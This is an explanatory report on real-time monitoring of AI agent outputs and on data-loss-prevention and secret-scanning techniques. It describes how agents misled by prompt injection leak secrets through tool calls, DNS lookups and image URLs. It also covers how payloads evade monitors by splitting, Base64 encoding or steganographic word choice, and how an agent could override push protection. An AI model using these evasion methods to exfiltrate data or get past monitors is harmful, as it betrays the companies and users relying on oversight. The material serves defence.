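# Monitoring AI agent outputs in real time when secrets or harmful content are split or encoded

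## What a real-time monitor sees, and what splitting and encoding hide from it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a mail client. A monitor is a program, or a second model, that inspects the agent's output and can flag, hold or block it. A real-time monitor does this while the agent works. Reviewing the logs later can explain a leak but not prevent it. Companies that run agents mostly worry about two kinds of output: secrets, such as passwords and customer records, that leave the company's systems, and harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, that reaches someone who asked for it.

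Secrets and harmful content are harder to catch when they are split or encoded. A monitor usually judges an output piece by piece, so a password sent in fragments or in other symbols may never look like a password. This is a current problem. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, collectively called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to click anything.

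### Tokens and streaming

Language models produce text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the English average at about four characters per token, or roughly 75 words per 100 tokens. Reasoning models also generate tokens for internal working that do not appear in the answer, so a monitor that reads only the answer misses them.

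An application can deliver a model's reply all at once, or it can stream the reply, passing on the beginning while the model is still generating the rest. Streaming lets the user start reading sooner, but the monitor then has only unfinished text to judge. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate". Developers can request moderation scores with a reply, but the scores arrive only after the full output has been generated.

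A single piece can hold very little text. Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, applies its content filter every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), but developers can change the interval. An interval of three characters splits AWS's short example greeting into six pieces and divides the word "agent" between two of them. An interval of 50 leaves most words intact but can still split a long access key.

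### The ways out

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page and save the summary in a file. The agent's context (all the text the model can read) also contains a password from an earlier task, which could leak in several ways.

The most obvious place for a password to appear is the reply on the employee's screen. If the employee is entitled to see the password, showing it is not a leak, which is one reason a monitor cannot identify leaks from the string alone.

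The reply may also contain a link or an image, which the model writes as text containing a web address. The client, the program that displays the reply, may load an embedded image or a link preview in the background, and each request sends the full address to the server. Servers commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets the model to put a private value into the address can read it in the log.

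To open the supplier's page, the agent made a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, in this case a URL. These arguments need not appear in the agent's reply. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages and had an agent built on a small open model summarise the pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through network requests, while the final reply stayed harmless. The researchers had made conditions easy for the attacker, so the success rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The 95% figure is more informative because it describes where the data went once an attack had worked. A monitor on the chat window would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

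Saving the summary takes a tool call too. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* gives the example of a tool that writes a file from two arguments, a filename and a list of lines. The application receives the arguments as fragments of a string, which it joins and then parses. By default, Anthropic's servers hold each argument value until it is complete and valid, but a developer who wants lower latency can switch that off and receive the fragments as the model writes them. A monitor that reads those fragments has the same problem as one that reads a streamed reply, but it can easily wait for the complete arguments because the tool can't run without them. A file saved to a local disk poses a different problem, because it leaks nothing until a shared folder synchronises or a colleague publishes the project, perhaps long after the agent's session has ended.

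Engineers call all such outflow egress, and the list of paths is open-ended. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described weaknesses in Salesforce's agents that exposed customer records through DNS, the system computers use to look up a site's network address from its name. The lookup alone can carry the data, before any page loads.

### Whole, split, encoded, hidden

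On any of these paths the payload, i.e. the secret or the harmful text, can travel in four forms.

A *whole* payload appears in the output unsplit and unencoded. Some secrets have a recognisable format, so the monitor can detect them by pattern matching alone. For other payloads it needs context, because sixteen digits may be a card number or an order number, and a paragraph on a toxic gas may be a reply to a safety officer or a poisoner.

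A *split* payload consists of pieces that each look harmless. In one part of their experiment, Lan and colleagues had the agent send a secret as four fragments in four separate requests. A four-character fragment can pass for the usage data that programs routinely send to their developers. To detect a split payload within one reply, the monitor has to carry an unfinished match over from one chunk to the next. To detect one across tool calls, it needs a record of what the agent has already sent and to whom.

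An *encoded* payload is one rewritten in other symbols by a reversible rule. Base64, a common encoding that represents any data with 64 letters, digits and signs, turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=". A filter that searches for the original word finds nothing, so the monitor must decode the text first. That works for encodings it knows, but two parties can always agree on one it doesn't know, and a language model can follow a newly invented rule. When Lan and colleagues tested a keyword filter on outgoing addresses, it fired in only 23.3% of runs, which they took as consistent with the model sometimes encoding or reformatting the secret. However, they recorded no leak in the other runs either, so the low rate only hints at this explanation.

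The fourth form is a message *hidden in ordinary text*, known as steganography. If sender and receiver agree that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, every sentence with a free choice between the two words can carry one bit, so a 128-bit key takes 128 such sentences. The text contains no visible code to decode, and context helps little when both words fit equally well. The defender can still limit how many requests the agent makes, how long they are, and how freely it words them. These limits cap the channel capacity, which is the maximum number of bits a path can carry.

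The forms also combine. Base64 text in fragments may decode to gibberish piece by piece, so a monitor has to join before it decodes.

Lan and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by tracking provenance, a record of where data came from, regardless of what form the data takes. The system would label everything from the web page as untrusted, and any tool argument that the page influenced would inherit the label. The label would then reveal the attack even if a fragment looked harmless. They outline this as a direction but did not build it. The hard part is deciding which arguments the page influenced, since a language model can draw on anything in its context for every token it writes.

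### An agent that someone misled, and a user who asks

Either of two different people may be behind a bad output. One is an outsider who misleads the agent by prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines this as placing instructions in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre uses the term more broadly. It calls this kind indirect injection, and also includes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

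Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that the usual countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone else can trick into using its legitimate powers on their behalf.

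In OpenAI's experience, filters on what an agent reads do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One example is a 2025 email that posed as a friendly follow-up on some restructuring papers and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance" system. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI therefore also looks at the actions an attack depends on. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An output monitor guards the sink, which it can do even if it has not recognised the input as an attack.

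The other person is a user who wants forbidden content for himself. He may write a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the monitor in *SentGuard* with such prompts in mind. The payload is meant to arrive in the visible reply, without an outside server, and the user can ask for it encoded or in parts, then decode or reassemble it himself.

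A defence against prompt injection can be worthless against a jailbreak, and vice versa. Restricting which servers an agent may contact helps considerably against injection but not at all against a jailbreak. Asking the user to confirm an action ("send this address to this site?") may protect a victim of injection, but a user who wants the forbidden text will say yes. The evidence is also in different places. The user's own messages may reveal a jailbreak, whereas the victim of an injection has asked for something innocent, like a summary, and the evidence is in the web page.

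### Memory, timing and the response to a flag

A monitor's designer has to decide how much past output it keeps. A monitor that checks only the current piece misses every split payload. If it instead rereads everything each time a new piece arrives, the total work grows with the square of the output's length. Many designs keep a compact summary of the text so far and discard it when the reply or session ends, so they miss payloads spread over several sessions.

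A monitor can check each chunk of output before or after releasing it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, points out that a control that detects a prohibited pattern after releasing the chunk that completed it cannot recall that chunk. Amazon Bedrock lets customers choose between two modes, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds each chunk until the filter has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so a detection blocks only later chunks. Masking, which hides details such as phone numbers and lets the rest through, is available only in synchronous mode, which makes sense, since text the user has already received can't be masked.

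Checking output before release requires deciding how much text to hold back. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels every token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the model generates it. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts, and that a verdict on the full reply comes too late. Their monitor checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and a buffer shows the user only sentences that have passed.

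A monitor that raises a flag can then end the reply, mask part of it, log the flag for a human to read, or ask the user to confirm. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI's safeguard either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. However, OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

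### Why most alarms are false

How often a monitor interrupts for nothing depends on its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A rate that sounds tiny can still swamp the real alarms. Take a company whose agents produce one million outputs a day, 20 of them real leaks, and a monitor that detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

- true alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
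- false alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 83 hours to check the day's false alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the real event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through the same proportions for break-ins to computer networks, with a million log records a day, 20 of them from an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged all 20, a 0.1% false alarm rate would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were correct. Axelsson expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore such a detector.

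In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% barely helps, because it adds only one true alarm a day. Cutting the false positive rate to one in 100,000 removes about 990 false alarms a day, so that roughly two in three of the remaining alarms are real.

Current monitors for harmful content are far from that on their makers' own tests. Yu and colleagues report a streaming false positive rate of 7.41% for their monitor, which they call low, but at that rate a million harmless replies would produce about 74,000 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary office traffic, because safety benchmarks contain a lot of borderline material. Streaming itself accounts for part of the problem, since a safe reply counts as wrongly flagged if the monitor flags it at any point, and a 20-sentence reply gives it 20 chances to do so. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance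 of error, about 2% of such replies would be flagged.

Splitting and encoding make this worse. Axelsson warned that a pattern made more general to catch more variations of an attack also fires more often on innocent activity. A monitor that joins fragments and tries decodings has the same problem because it tests many more strings per output, and any of them can match by accident.

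## Data loss prevention on company networks

Companies had to stop secrets from leaving their networks long before they used AI agents. Employees email spreadsheets to the wrong person, upload contracts to websites, and sometimes steal customer lists. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect files and outgoing traffic for sensitive data, then log what they find, issue a warning, or block the transfer. They run on laptops, in mail servers, or at a gateway that all the company's web traffic passes through. They recognise sensitive data by its format, or by comparing it with a list of known values or with known documents.

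### Patterns with a checksum

Payment card numbers suit pattern matching because they have a built-in check. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes the detector in Purview, the company's DLP product. The detector searches for 14 to 19 digits, with or without separators, that pass the Luhn test, and it ignores numbers reserved for testing.

The Luhn test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number, the doubled digits contribute 8 + 7 × 2 = 22 and the other eight contribute 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail.

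The test was designed to catch typing errors and is a weak filter for secrets, since one random number in ten passes it. If a company sends out a million random 16-digit order numbers, about 100,000 of them would pass the test as valid card numbers. Purview therefore reports a high-confidence match only if it also finds supporting evidence, such as an expiry date, within 300 characters of the number. The evidence must lie entirely inside that window. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives the example of a Social Security number that fails to match because the window cuts off part of the name next to it. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* suggests that administrators vary the response by confidence level, for example by blocking high-confidence matches and only sending a notification for the rest.

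This kind of context is hard for a streaming monitor to use. If Amazon's filter checks text every 50 characters, a card number and its expiry date can be several chunks apart. If the date comes after the number, the monitor has to either hold the number back for up to 300 more characters or decide with less evidence.

False positive rates depend heavily on what a company's ordinary files contain, so a rate measured at one company is a poor predictor of the rate at another. Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026) describes a preview feature, announced in February 2026, that lets administrators run a sample file against one or all of Purview's detectors. The feature helps them choose detectors, but a handful of sample files can't establish a false positive rate.

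### Exact values

A company that knows which values are secret can search for them directly. With a method called exact data match, it gives the DLP tool a table of those values, such as its customers' account numbers. Microsoft allows the table to have up to 100 million rows and to be updated daily.

The DLP provider does not need a readable copy of the table. According to Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table for exact data match*, the customer hashes the table with a salt and uploads only the result. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but there is no practical way to compute the input from the output. A salt is an extra value mixed into the input, which a thief who stole the table would need in order to recover short numbers by guessing. Without a salt, the thief could quickly hash all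 one billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for matches in the table.

To check a message, the tool picks out candidate strings, hashes them in the same way, and looks them up. Details such as capital letters and spaces have to match, because a tiny difference in the input produces an unrelated hash. Netskope, another DLP vendor, therefore rewrites values in one standard form before hashing them.

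Microsoft says that exact matching produces fewer false positives than pattern matching, and arithmetic supports this. If a company has 100 million card numbers on file, a random 16-digit number has about a one in 100 million chance of being among them, compared with a one in ten chance of passing the Luhn test. However, the hash of part of a number bears no relation to the hash of the whole, so a split secret won't match unless it is put back together before the lookup.

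### Fingerprints of documents

Document fingerprinting detects partial copies by storing hashes of many short, overlapping pieces of a document's text. It can flag two paragraphs that an employee copied from a contract, which an exact match on the whole contract would miss.

A piece of *k* consecutive characters is called a *k*-gram. A text has almost as many *k*-grams as characters, so hashing each one from scratch would be slow. Richard Karp and Michael Rabin solved this with a rolling hash, which treats the characters as digits of a number in some base *b*. When the window moves one character to the right, the program removes the first digit, shifts the rest and adds the new one:

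H(c₂…cₖ₊₁) = (H(c₁…cₖ) − c₁·bᵏ⁻¹)·b + cₖ₊₁

With decimal digits and a window of three, moving along 3141 from 314 to 141 gives (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the window is. Real systems keep only the remainder after division by a large number, to keep the hashes a manageable size.

Storing every hash would take more space than the documents themselves. Keeping every tenth hash fails because inserting one character at the start of a copy shifts all the positions. Keeping only hashes divisible by some number *p* makes the choice depend on the text instead of its position, but long stretches of text may contain no such hash.

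Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) closed those gaps in *Winnowing*. Their algorithm keeps the smallest hash in every window of *w* consecutive hashes, taking the rightmost if there is a tie. Neighbouring windows often share the same smallest hash, so the algorithm stores few fingerprints. The paper's example is a line from a pop song, which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun" without spaces and punctuation. The paper gives the line's 17 five-character pieces made-up hashes, starting with 77, 74, 42, 17, 98 and 50. The first window of four ends with 17, its smallest hash, so the algorithm keeps it. The next two windows contain the same 17 and add nothing. Over the whole line, the algorithm keeps five hashes: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

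Any shared passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters contains a full window of hashes. The algorithm selects the same hash from that window in both documents, so it always finds the match. In the song example, the guarantee starts at eight characters. On random text, winnowing keeps a share of 2/(*w* + 1) of all hashes. Any algorithm that selects from each window by its contents alone must provably keep at least 1.5/(*w* + 1) to give the same guarantee.

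They also tested the method on 500,000 web pages with *k* = 50 and *w* = 100. Winnowing kept about 2% of nearly two billion hashes and guaranteed to find any shared passage of at least 149 characters. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 took about the same space but left one run of 29,983 characters without a fingerprint, so someone could have copied that entire passage unnoticed. The likely cause was repetitive text, which produces few distinct hashes and therefore few chances that one is divisible by 50.

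The best evidence on false alarms comes from MOSS, a service that Aiken has run since 1997 to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. In several years of use, nobody reported a false match caused by two different pieces having the same hash. Coincidental similarity is a bigger risk. Schleimer and colleagues found that for each type of document, making the piece length *k* slightly too small suddenly produced many obviously false matches. Standard passages also cause false matches, so MOSS fingerprints the material that an instructor hands out and discards any match with it. A DLP tool needs a similar exception for legal clauses that appear in both confidential and public contracts. MOSS's task is also easier than a blocking monitor's, because MOSS ranks suspicious pairs for a human to review.

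Fingerprints don't help with short secrets. Microsoft Purview requires a fingerprint's template to have at least 256 characters, far more than a password or an access key has.

### Matching across chunk boundaries

All these methods can fail on a stream if the monitor treats each chunk as a separate text. For example, a monitor searching for a 40-character access key in 50-character chunks will miss it if one chunk ends with the first 23 characters of the key and the next begins with the other 17.

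The monitor can avoid this by keeping the last 39 characters and putting them in front of the next chunk. It then searches 89 characters and finds the whole key. It never needs to keep more than 39, because the previous search would already have found a key if all 40 characters had arrived. In general, a search for strings of up to *L* characters has to carry over *L* − 1. The work per chunk stays constant, whereas rereading the entire output would take longer each time.

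If the monitor keeps a copy of the last 39 characters but releases the text at once, it detects the key in the example only after 23 characters have already gone out. To prevent this, it must hold back the last 39 characters of the stream until more text arrives or the reply ends. That is roughly ten tokens of ordinary English, a short delay for someone reading a reply.

A monitor that has the secrets in readable form can release text with less delay. For each secret, it can track how many of the opening characters match the end of the text so far. If that number is zero for every secret, it can release everything immediately. If the output ends with the first three characters of a password, it holds back only those three. A monitor that has only hashes cannot do this, because the hash of a full password cannot be used to recognize its first three characters. To get the shorter delays, the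 company therefore has to give the monitor a readable list of its secrets.

For fingerprints, the monitor keeps the last *k* − 1 characters and the current window of hashes. None of this helps when a sentence separates two halves of a key, because no stretch of 40 characters then contains the whole key, however long the buffer is. The monitor would have to try joining non-adjacent pieces, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

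### Decoding before matching

These searches miss an encoded secret even when it isn't split. If the encoding is known, the monitor can either decode the text and search the result, or search for the encoded form of each secret, which is more complicated than it sounds.

Base64 takes three bytes at a time, which is 24 bits, and writes them as four characters of six bits each. The characters therefore depend on where a string falls within its group of three bytes. The word "password" comes out in three different ways, depending on how many bytes precede it. The characters at the edges also mix in bits from the neighbouring text, so only the middle ones are predictable:

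| Bytes before "password" | Characters that always appear |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, … | cGFzc3dvcm |
| 1, 4, 7, … | Bhc3N3b3Jk |
| 2, 5, 8, … | wYXNzd29yZ |

A monitor that searches for only the first form can miss a secret at two thirds of the possible positions. Searching for all three forms works for a known secret, but not for a pattern such as "any valid card number", which matches too many values to list. The monitor has to decode the data before it can search for such patterns.

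Decoding a stream brings back the boundary problem. Base64 text is decoded in groups of four characters, so a monitor that starts in the middle of a group gets gibberish. The monitor must carry over up to three characters of an unfinished group, as well as the last part of the decoded text. Encodings can also be nested. A program may compress a file, convert it to Base64, and put the result in a web address, where some symbols must be encoded again. Decoding each layer takes time, so the monitor must limit how many layers it decodes. Many ordinary words and identifiers are also valid Base64, which adds to the accidental matches.

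This approach doesn't work on encrypted text, because the monitor can't recover it without the key. The monitor may still detect that unreadable data is leaving the network.

### When monitor and receiver reassemble differently

Joining fragments helps only if the monitor joins them the same way the receiver does. Network engineers learned this in the 1990s from intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for known attacks. These systems looked for incoming attacks rather than outgoing secrets, but they also had to join fragments the way the receiver would.

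Internet traffic can be split at two levels. TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic, divides data into numbered segments, and the Internet Protocol (IP), one level below, may cut packets into smaller fragments. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four commercial monitoring products with a web request known to signal an attack. All four recognised the request when it arrived in order with one character per TCP segment, but none recognised it in IP fragments, even when the fragments arrived in order. One product could reassemble fragments in a separate test, but its pattern matching still failed on a TCP stream sent in fragments. Three products also missed the request when a single TCP segment arrived out of order.

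Better programming could fix those faults, but overlapping fragments were a harder problem. When two fragments overlap and contain different data, the version the receiver keeps depends on its operating system. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT kept the old data, while Linux accepted the new data in some cases. Without information about the receiver's operating system, a monitor could not determine which text the receiver would read. Making the monitor stricter did not solve this, because its copy would be missing characters whenever it rejected packets that the receiver accepted. If it accepted packets that the receiver rejected, its copy would contain extra characters, which can break up a pattern.

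Reassembly also takes memory. An attacker can send many fragments that never form a complete packet, until the monitor runs out of space or discards them. If the monitor discards them before the receiver does, the remaining pieces can still complete an attack at the receiver. The tested systems only read copies of the traffic, so when a monitor crashed, the network kept running without protection. An output monitor that scans in the background has the same weakness if the application keeps running after the scanner stops.

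Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, which sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites ambiguous packets before passing them on, so that the monitor and the receiver interpret them the same way. Their program handled 100,000 packets a second in a test that copied packets within a computer's memory, and they estimated that a faster version could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions. More thorough normalisation requires more memory, slows traffic and changes more of how the two ends communicate. A post on the IDS mailing list mentions other options, including monitors that adapt to each receiver and receivers that help the monitor in real time. Both give the monitor information it can't get from the traffic alone.

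### Measuring how much leaves

Data loss prevention (DLP) works best when nobody is trying to evade it. Borders and Prakash (2008), in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, judged that DLP systems were effective against accidental and plain-text leaks but fundamentally unable to detect encrypted ones. They also cited a 2007 survey in which leaks by insiders were the most common security threat. But insiders may be careless or malicious, so the ranking doesn't show what share of leaks DLP could stop.

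Their alternative was to measure how much information a message could contain, instead of checking whether it contained a secret. The raw size of the traffic is a poor measure of this. In one of their tests, half an hour on a social network generated over 1.3 megabytes of outgoing requests, enough to hold about 195,000 card numbers, but almost all of that data was predictable. A browser repeats its version number and preferred language in every request, returns cookies the server gave it, and requests addresses it found on earlier pages.

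The method predicts each request from earlier traffic and counts only the differences. It measures them mainly by edit distance, the size of the list of changes that turns one string into another. When a user clicks one of *n* links on a page, identifying the link takes log₂ *n* bits. For form fields, the method counts only what the user changed. The result does not depend on how someone hides the data, because any hidden message has to appear as a difference from the prediction.

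A more advanced version appeared in 2009 in Borders and Prakash's *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* and in Borders's patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*. The version in the application also runs the scripts on each page to find the addresses they generate. It counts timing too, because someone could encode a message in when requests are sent. For a click on one of 64 links within three seconds of the last request, the method counts two bits for the type of link, six for the choice of link and six for the timing. The total is 14 bits, less than two bytes, for a request that may be hundreds of bytes long.

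Borders tested the method on 30 days of browsing by ten people, a total of 507,505 requests. The average request was 980 bytes long, of which the method counted 15.8 bytes as possible new information. On average, it discounted about 98.5% of the raw size. Compression with gzip, which removes repeated strings but uses no information about web pages, left 132 bytes. A 100-kilobyte leak added to a day's browsing in short bursts was barely noticeable in the raw traffic but stood out clearly in the method's count of possible new information.

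Individual requests varied widely around these averages. Those that matched a known link came to a few bytes each, while many others came to a few hundred, partly because the addresses of advertisements and tracking images often contain random numbers or details of the user's computer. The test also left out the text of web mail to protect users' privacy, and email is mostly free text, which no method of this kind can predict.

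At the remaining average of 15.8 bytes, each person in the test still sent about 27 kilobytes of unexplained information a day, enough for some 3,700 card numbers at the rate from the social network example. The measurement limits bulk theft because a stolen database would stand out against that background. Pattern or exact matching is still necessary for small secrets, such as a single 40-character key, which would not stand out.

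The prototype was too slow for a busy network. It processed outgoing requests at a quarter of a megabit per second on a laptop, mostly because comparing addresses was slow. Borders presented it mainly as a tool for investigating leaks afterwards, and left the choice of alarm thresholds for live traffic to later research. The prototype also could not measure fully encrypted connections. To measure those, a company would have to route them through a gateway that decrypts them, or install software on each computer that hands over the encryption keys.

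### From employees to AI assistants

In 2025 and 2026, DLP vendors adapted their products to AI assistants, largely by applying their existing detectors in new places. Microsoft extended Purview to its assistant Copilot. A company can keep files and emails with a certain confidentiality label out of Copilot's answers, or stop Copilot from answering prompts that contain data such as card numbers. Other controls check what employees paste into public chatbots.

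These controls mostly concern what goes into the model. That helps when an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot, but it helps less when an agent has a legitimate reason to read the list and then sends part of it to the wrong place. The agent couldn't do its work without the list, so the company has to check its output as well.

Monitoring an AI agent's outputs is in some ways easier than checking an employee's traffic. The software that runs the agent handles each tool call before it is encrypted, so a monitor in that software doesn't need a decrypting gateway. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, its traffic may never pass through a gateway on the company's network. The software can also keep a list of the passwords and keys it has given the agent, which makes exact matching practical without a table of millions of records.

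The lesson about reassembly also applies to tool calls, which are usually structured text that two programs can interpret differently. If a call gives the destination address twice, the monitor might check the first one while the tool uses the second. The equivalent of a traffic normaliser would interpret each call once, reject anything ambiguous, and give the tool exactly the version that the monitor approved.

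Fingerprinting transfers less well to AI agents. It relies on people copying the documents they leak, which they usually do because rewriting takes effort. Language models routinely rewrite text, and a good summary of a confidential contract may not share a single 50-character passage with it. Decoding still works only for encodings the monitor knows.

Subtracting the predictable part of outgoing traffic and measuring the information left over would work for an agent that only follows links, since its requests are as predictable as those of a person browsing. But agents also write free text, such as search queries, emails and file names, which the monitor can't predict. It can still measure how much text leaves the network, but an ordinary email and one with a hidden key can produce the same measurement.

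## Secret scanning for code that agents write

If an agent writes an access key into a file, the key leaks when someone publishes the file. Code is usually published through GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, which keeps each project's files and their history in a repository. A programmer or an agent records changes as a commit on the local machine, uploads the commits with a push, and can then request a merge into the main version with a pull request. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

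Output is easier to check when an agent pushes code than when it streams a reply. The files in a push are complete, so the scanner doesn't have to join chunks, and nobody is waiting for the next sentence.

### Tokens made for scanners

An access token is a string that lets a program act on an account. Many of GitHub's older tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f). Git, the software underneath GitHub, labels commits with hashes in the same format, so a scanner could not tell a token from a harmless hash.

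GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a new format, and GitHub explained the design in *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats*. The new tokens also had 40 characters, in three parts:

- a four-character prefix that shows the type of token, such as "ghp_" for a personal access token
- 30 random characters, drawn from 62 letters and digits
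- a six-character checksum

The underscore does not occur in standard Base64 or in hexadecimal hashes, so neither can contain the prefix by accident. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring the false positive rate down to 0.5%.

The checksum removes most of the remaining errors. The standard CRC32 formula turns the rest of the token into a 32-bit number, which GitHub writes as six of the same 62 characters. Six characters allow 62⁶ ≈ 57 billion combinations, so random text after a prefix has about a one in 57 billion chance of ending in the right checksum, compared with a one in ten chance of passing the Luhn test. The scanner can calculate the checksum without querying GitHub's database.

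The tokens also became harder to guess, even though ten of the 40 characters are no longer random. An old token had 40 × log₂ 16 = 160 bits of randomness, and a new one has 30 × log₂ 62 ≈ 178.

Scanners have to be updated, however, when token formats change. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began to lengthen the tokens it issues to apps and automated workflows from 40 characters to about 520. The tokens still start with "ghs_", but GitHub warned that patterns written to match exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix may miss them. It now recommends a pattern that accepts 36 or more characters, including dots, hyphens and underscores.

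To catch a 520-character token, a streaming monitor would have to hold back 519 characters at all times instead of 39. The "ghs_" prefix avoids most of that delay, because the monitor can release text normally until the prefix appears and only then hold back what follows.

### Blocking a push

GitHub had long scanned public repositories for its own tokens, and in 2018 it extended the scans to tokens from cloud providers (GitHub, 2018). An alert about a public repository comes after the key is already exposed. Push protection, introduced in 2022, checks code before the repository accepts it. GitHub started with 69 patterns and included only token types it could detect accurately, because a false alarm would now interrupt a developer's work. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that push protection would be on by default for pushes to public repositories.

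According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, the feature covers pushes from the command line, edits and uploads on the website, and requests from other programs. It also covers GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools, but only for public repositories. When the scanner finds a secret, GitHub rejects the push and explains why. The programmer or agent then has to remove the secret from every commit that contains it before trying again, because a push uploads earlier commits as well as the latest one.

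By default, anyone with write access to a repository can override the block by choosing a reason. If they choose "I'll fix it later", GitHub opens an alert. If they choose "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive", GitHub creates an alert but marks it as closed. An agent working with a developer's credentials could presumably override the block too, and an agent intent on finishing its task has a reason to. Companies can prevent this by allowing only designated people to override the block. They also have to turn on protection for the repository, which is off by default, because the default protection for individual users creates no alert when someone overrides it.

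GitHub has since added checks before and after a push. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) describes scans that a coding agent can run through MCP before it commits anything. Since September 2026, companies can also block a pull request from merging until a scan has finished and someone has resolved every alert about secrets the pull request introduces, according to *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026). In November, GitHub added secret detection to its automated code reviews, according to *Copilot code review* (2026).

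If a prompt injection has taken over the agent, the scan at the push is more dependable because GitHub runs it on its own servers, where the agent can't skip it. The agent might skip a scan that it is supposed to start itself. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) warns that content which subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards running in the same process.

### Testing and revoking a found key

A correct checksum shows that a string has the form of a token, but the token may have expired. *How GitHub used secret scanning to reach inbox zero* describes a check that tests whether a token still works by using it to send one request, which asks only which user the token belongs to. If the server returns the user's name, the token works. If it returns an authentication error, the token is invalid or revoked. The check treats any other response, such as a notice of too many requests, as inconclusive.

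GitHub's first secret scan of its own code produced more than 20,000 alerts across some 15,000 repositories. About 18,000 of them came from five repositories and were for inactive secrets, either old credentials or realistic fakes used to test the scanner. That left over 2,000 alerts to investigate, and the whole clean-up took nine months. The share of inactive secrets would probably be lower at a company that doesn't build scanners.

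Even a harmless request uses a credential that may belong to someone else, so GitHub involved its lawyers and privacy staff. It also avoided follow-up requests that would access private data.

Once a key has leaked, the owner should revoke it, which means making the service stop accepting it, because deleting the text leaves copies in the repository's history and in other people's downloads. Some issuers revoke leaked keys automatically. Vercel's *New token formats and secret scanning* explains that the hosting company revokes its own keys when GitHub finds them in public code. Revocation makes keys easier to protect than other payloads, such as a customer's address or weapon instructions, which cannot be revoked.

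Many owners leave leaked keys active for years. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, retested keys that had been valid when it found them in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian also warns against ignoring keys that can't be tested, because many services offer no suitable way to check whether a key is valid.

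### Keys with no fixed format

Passwords and many companies' internal keys have no prefix or checksum. Scanners look for them partly by measuring how random a string appears. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. For a string in which character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all characters, it is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

bits per character. A string of identical characters scores 0. "Password" scores 2.75, because six of its letters occur once and the "s" twice. A random 40-character key made of letters and digits usually scores between 4.5 and 5, so a scanner might flag everything above 4.0.

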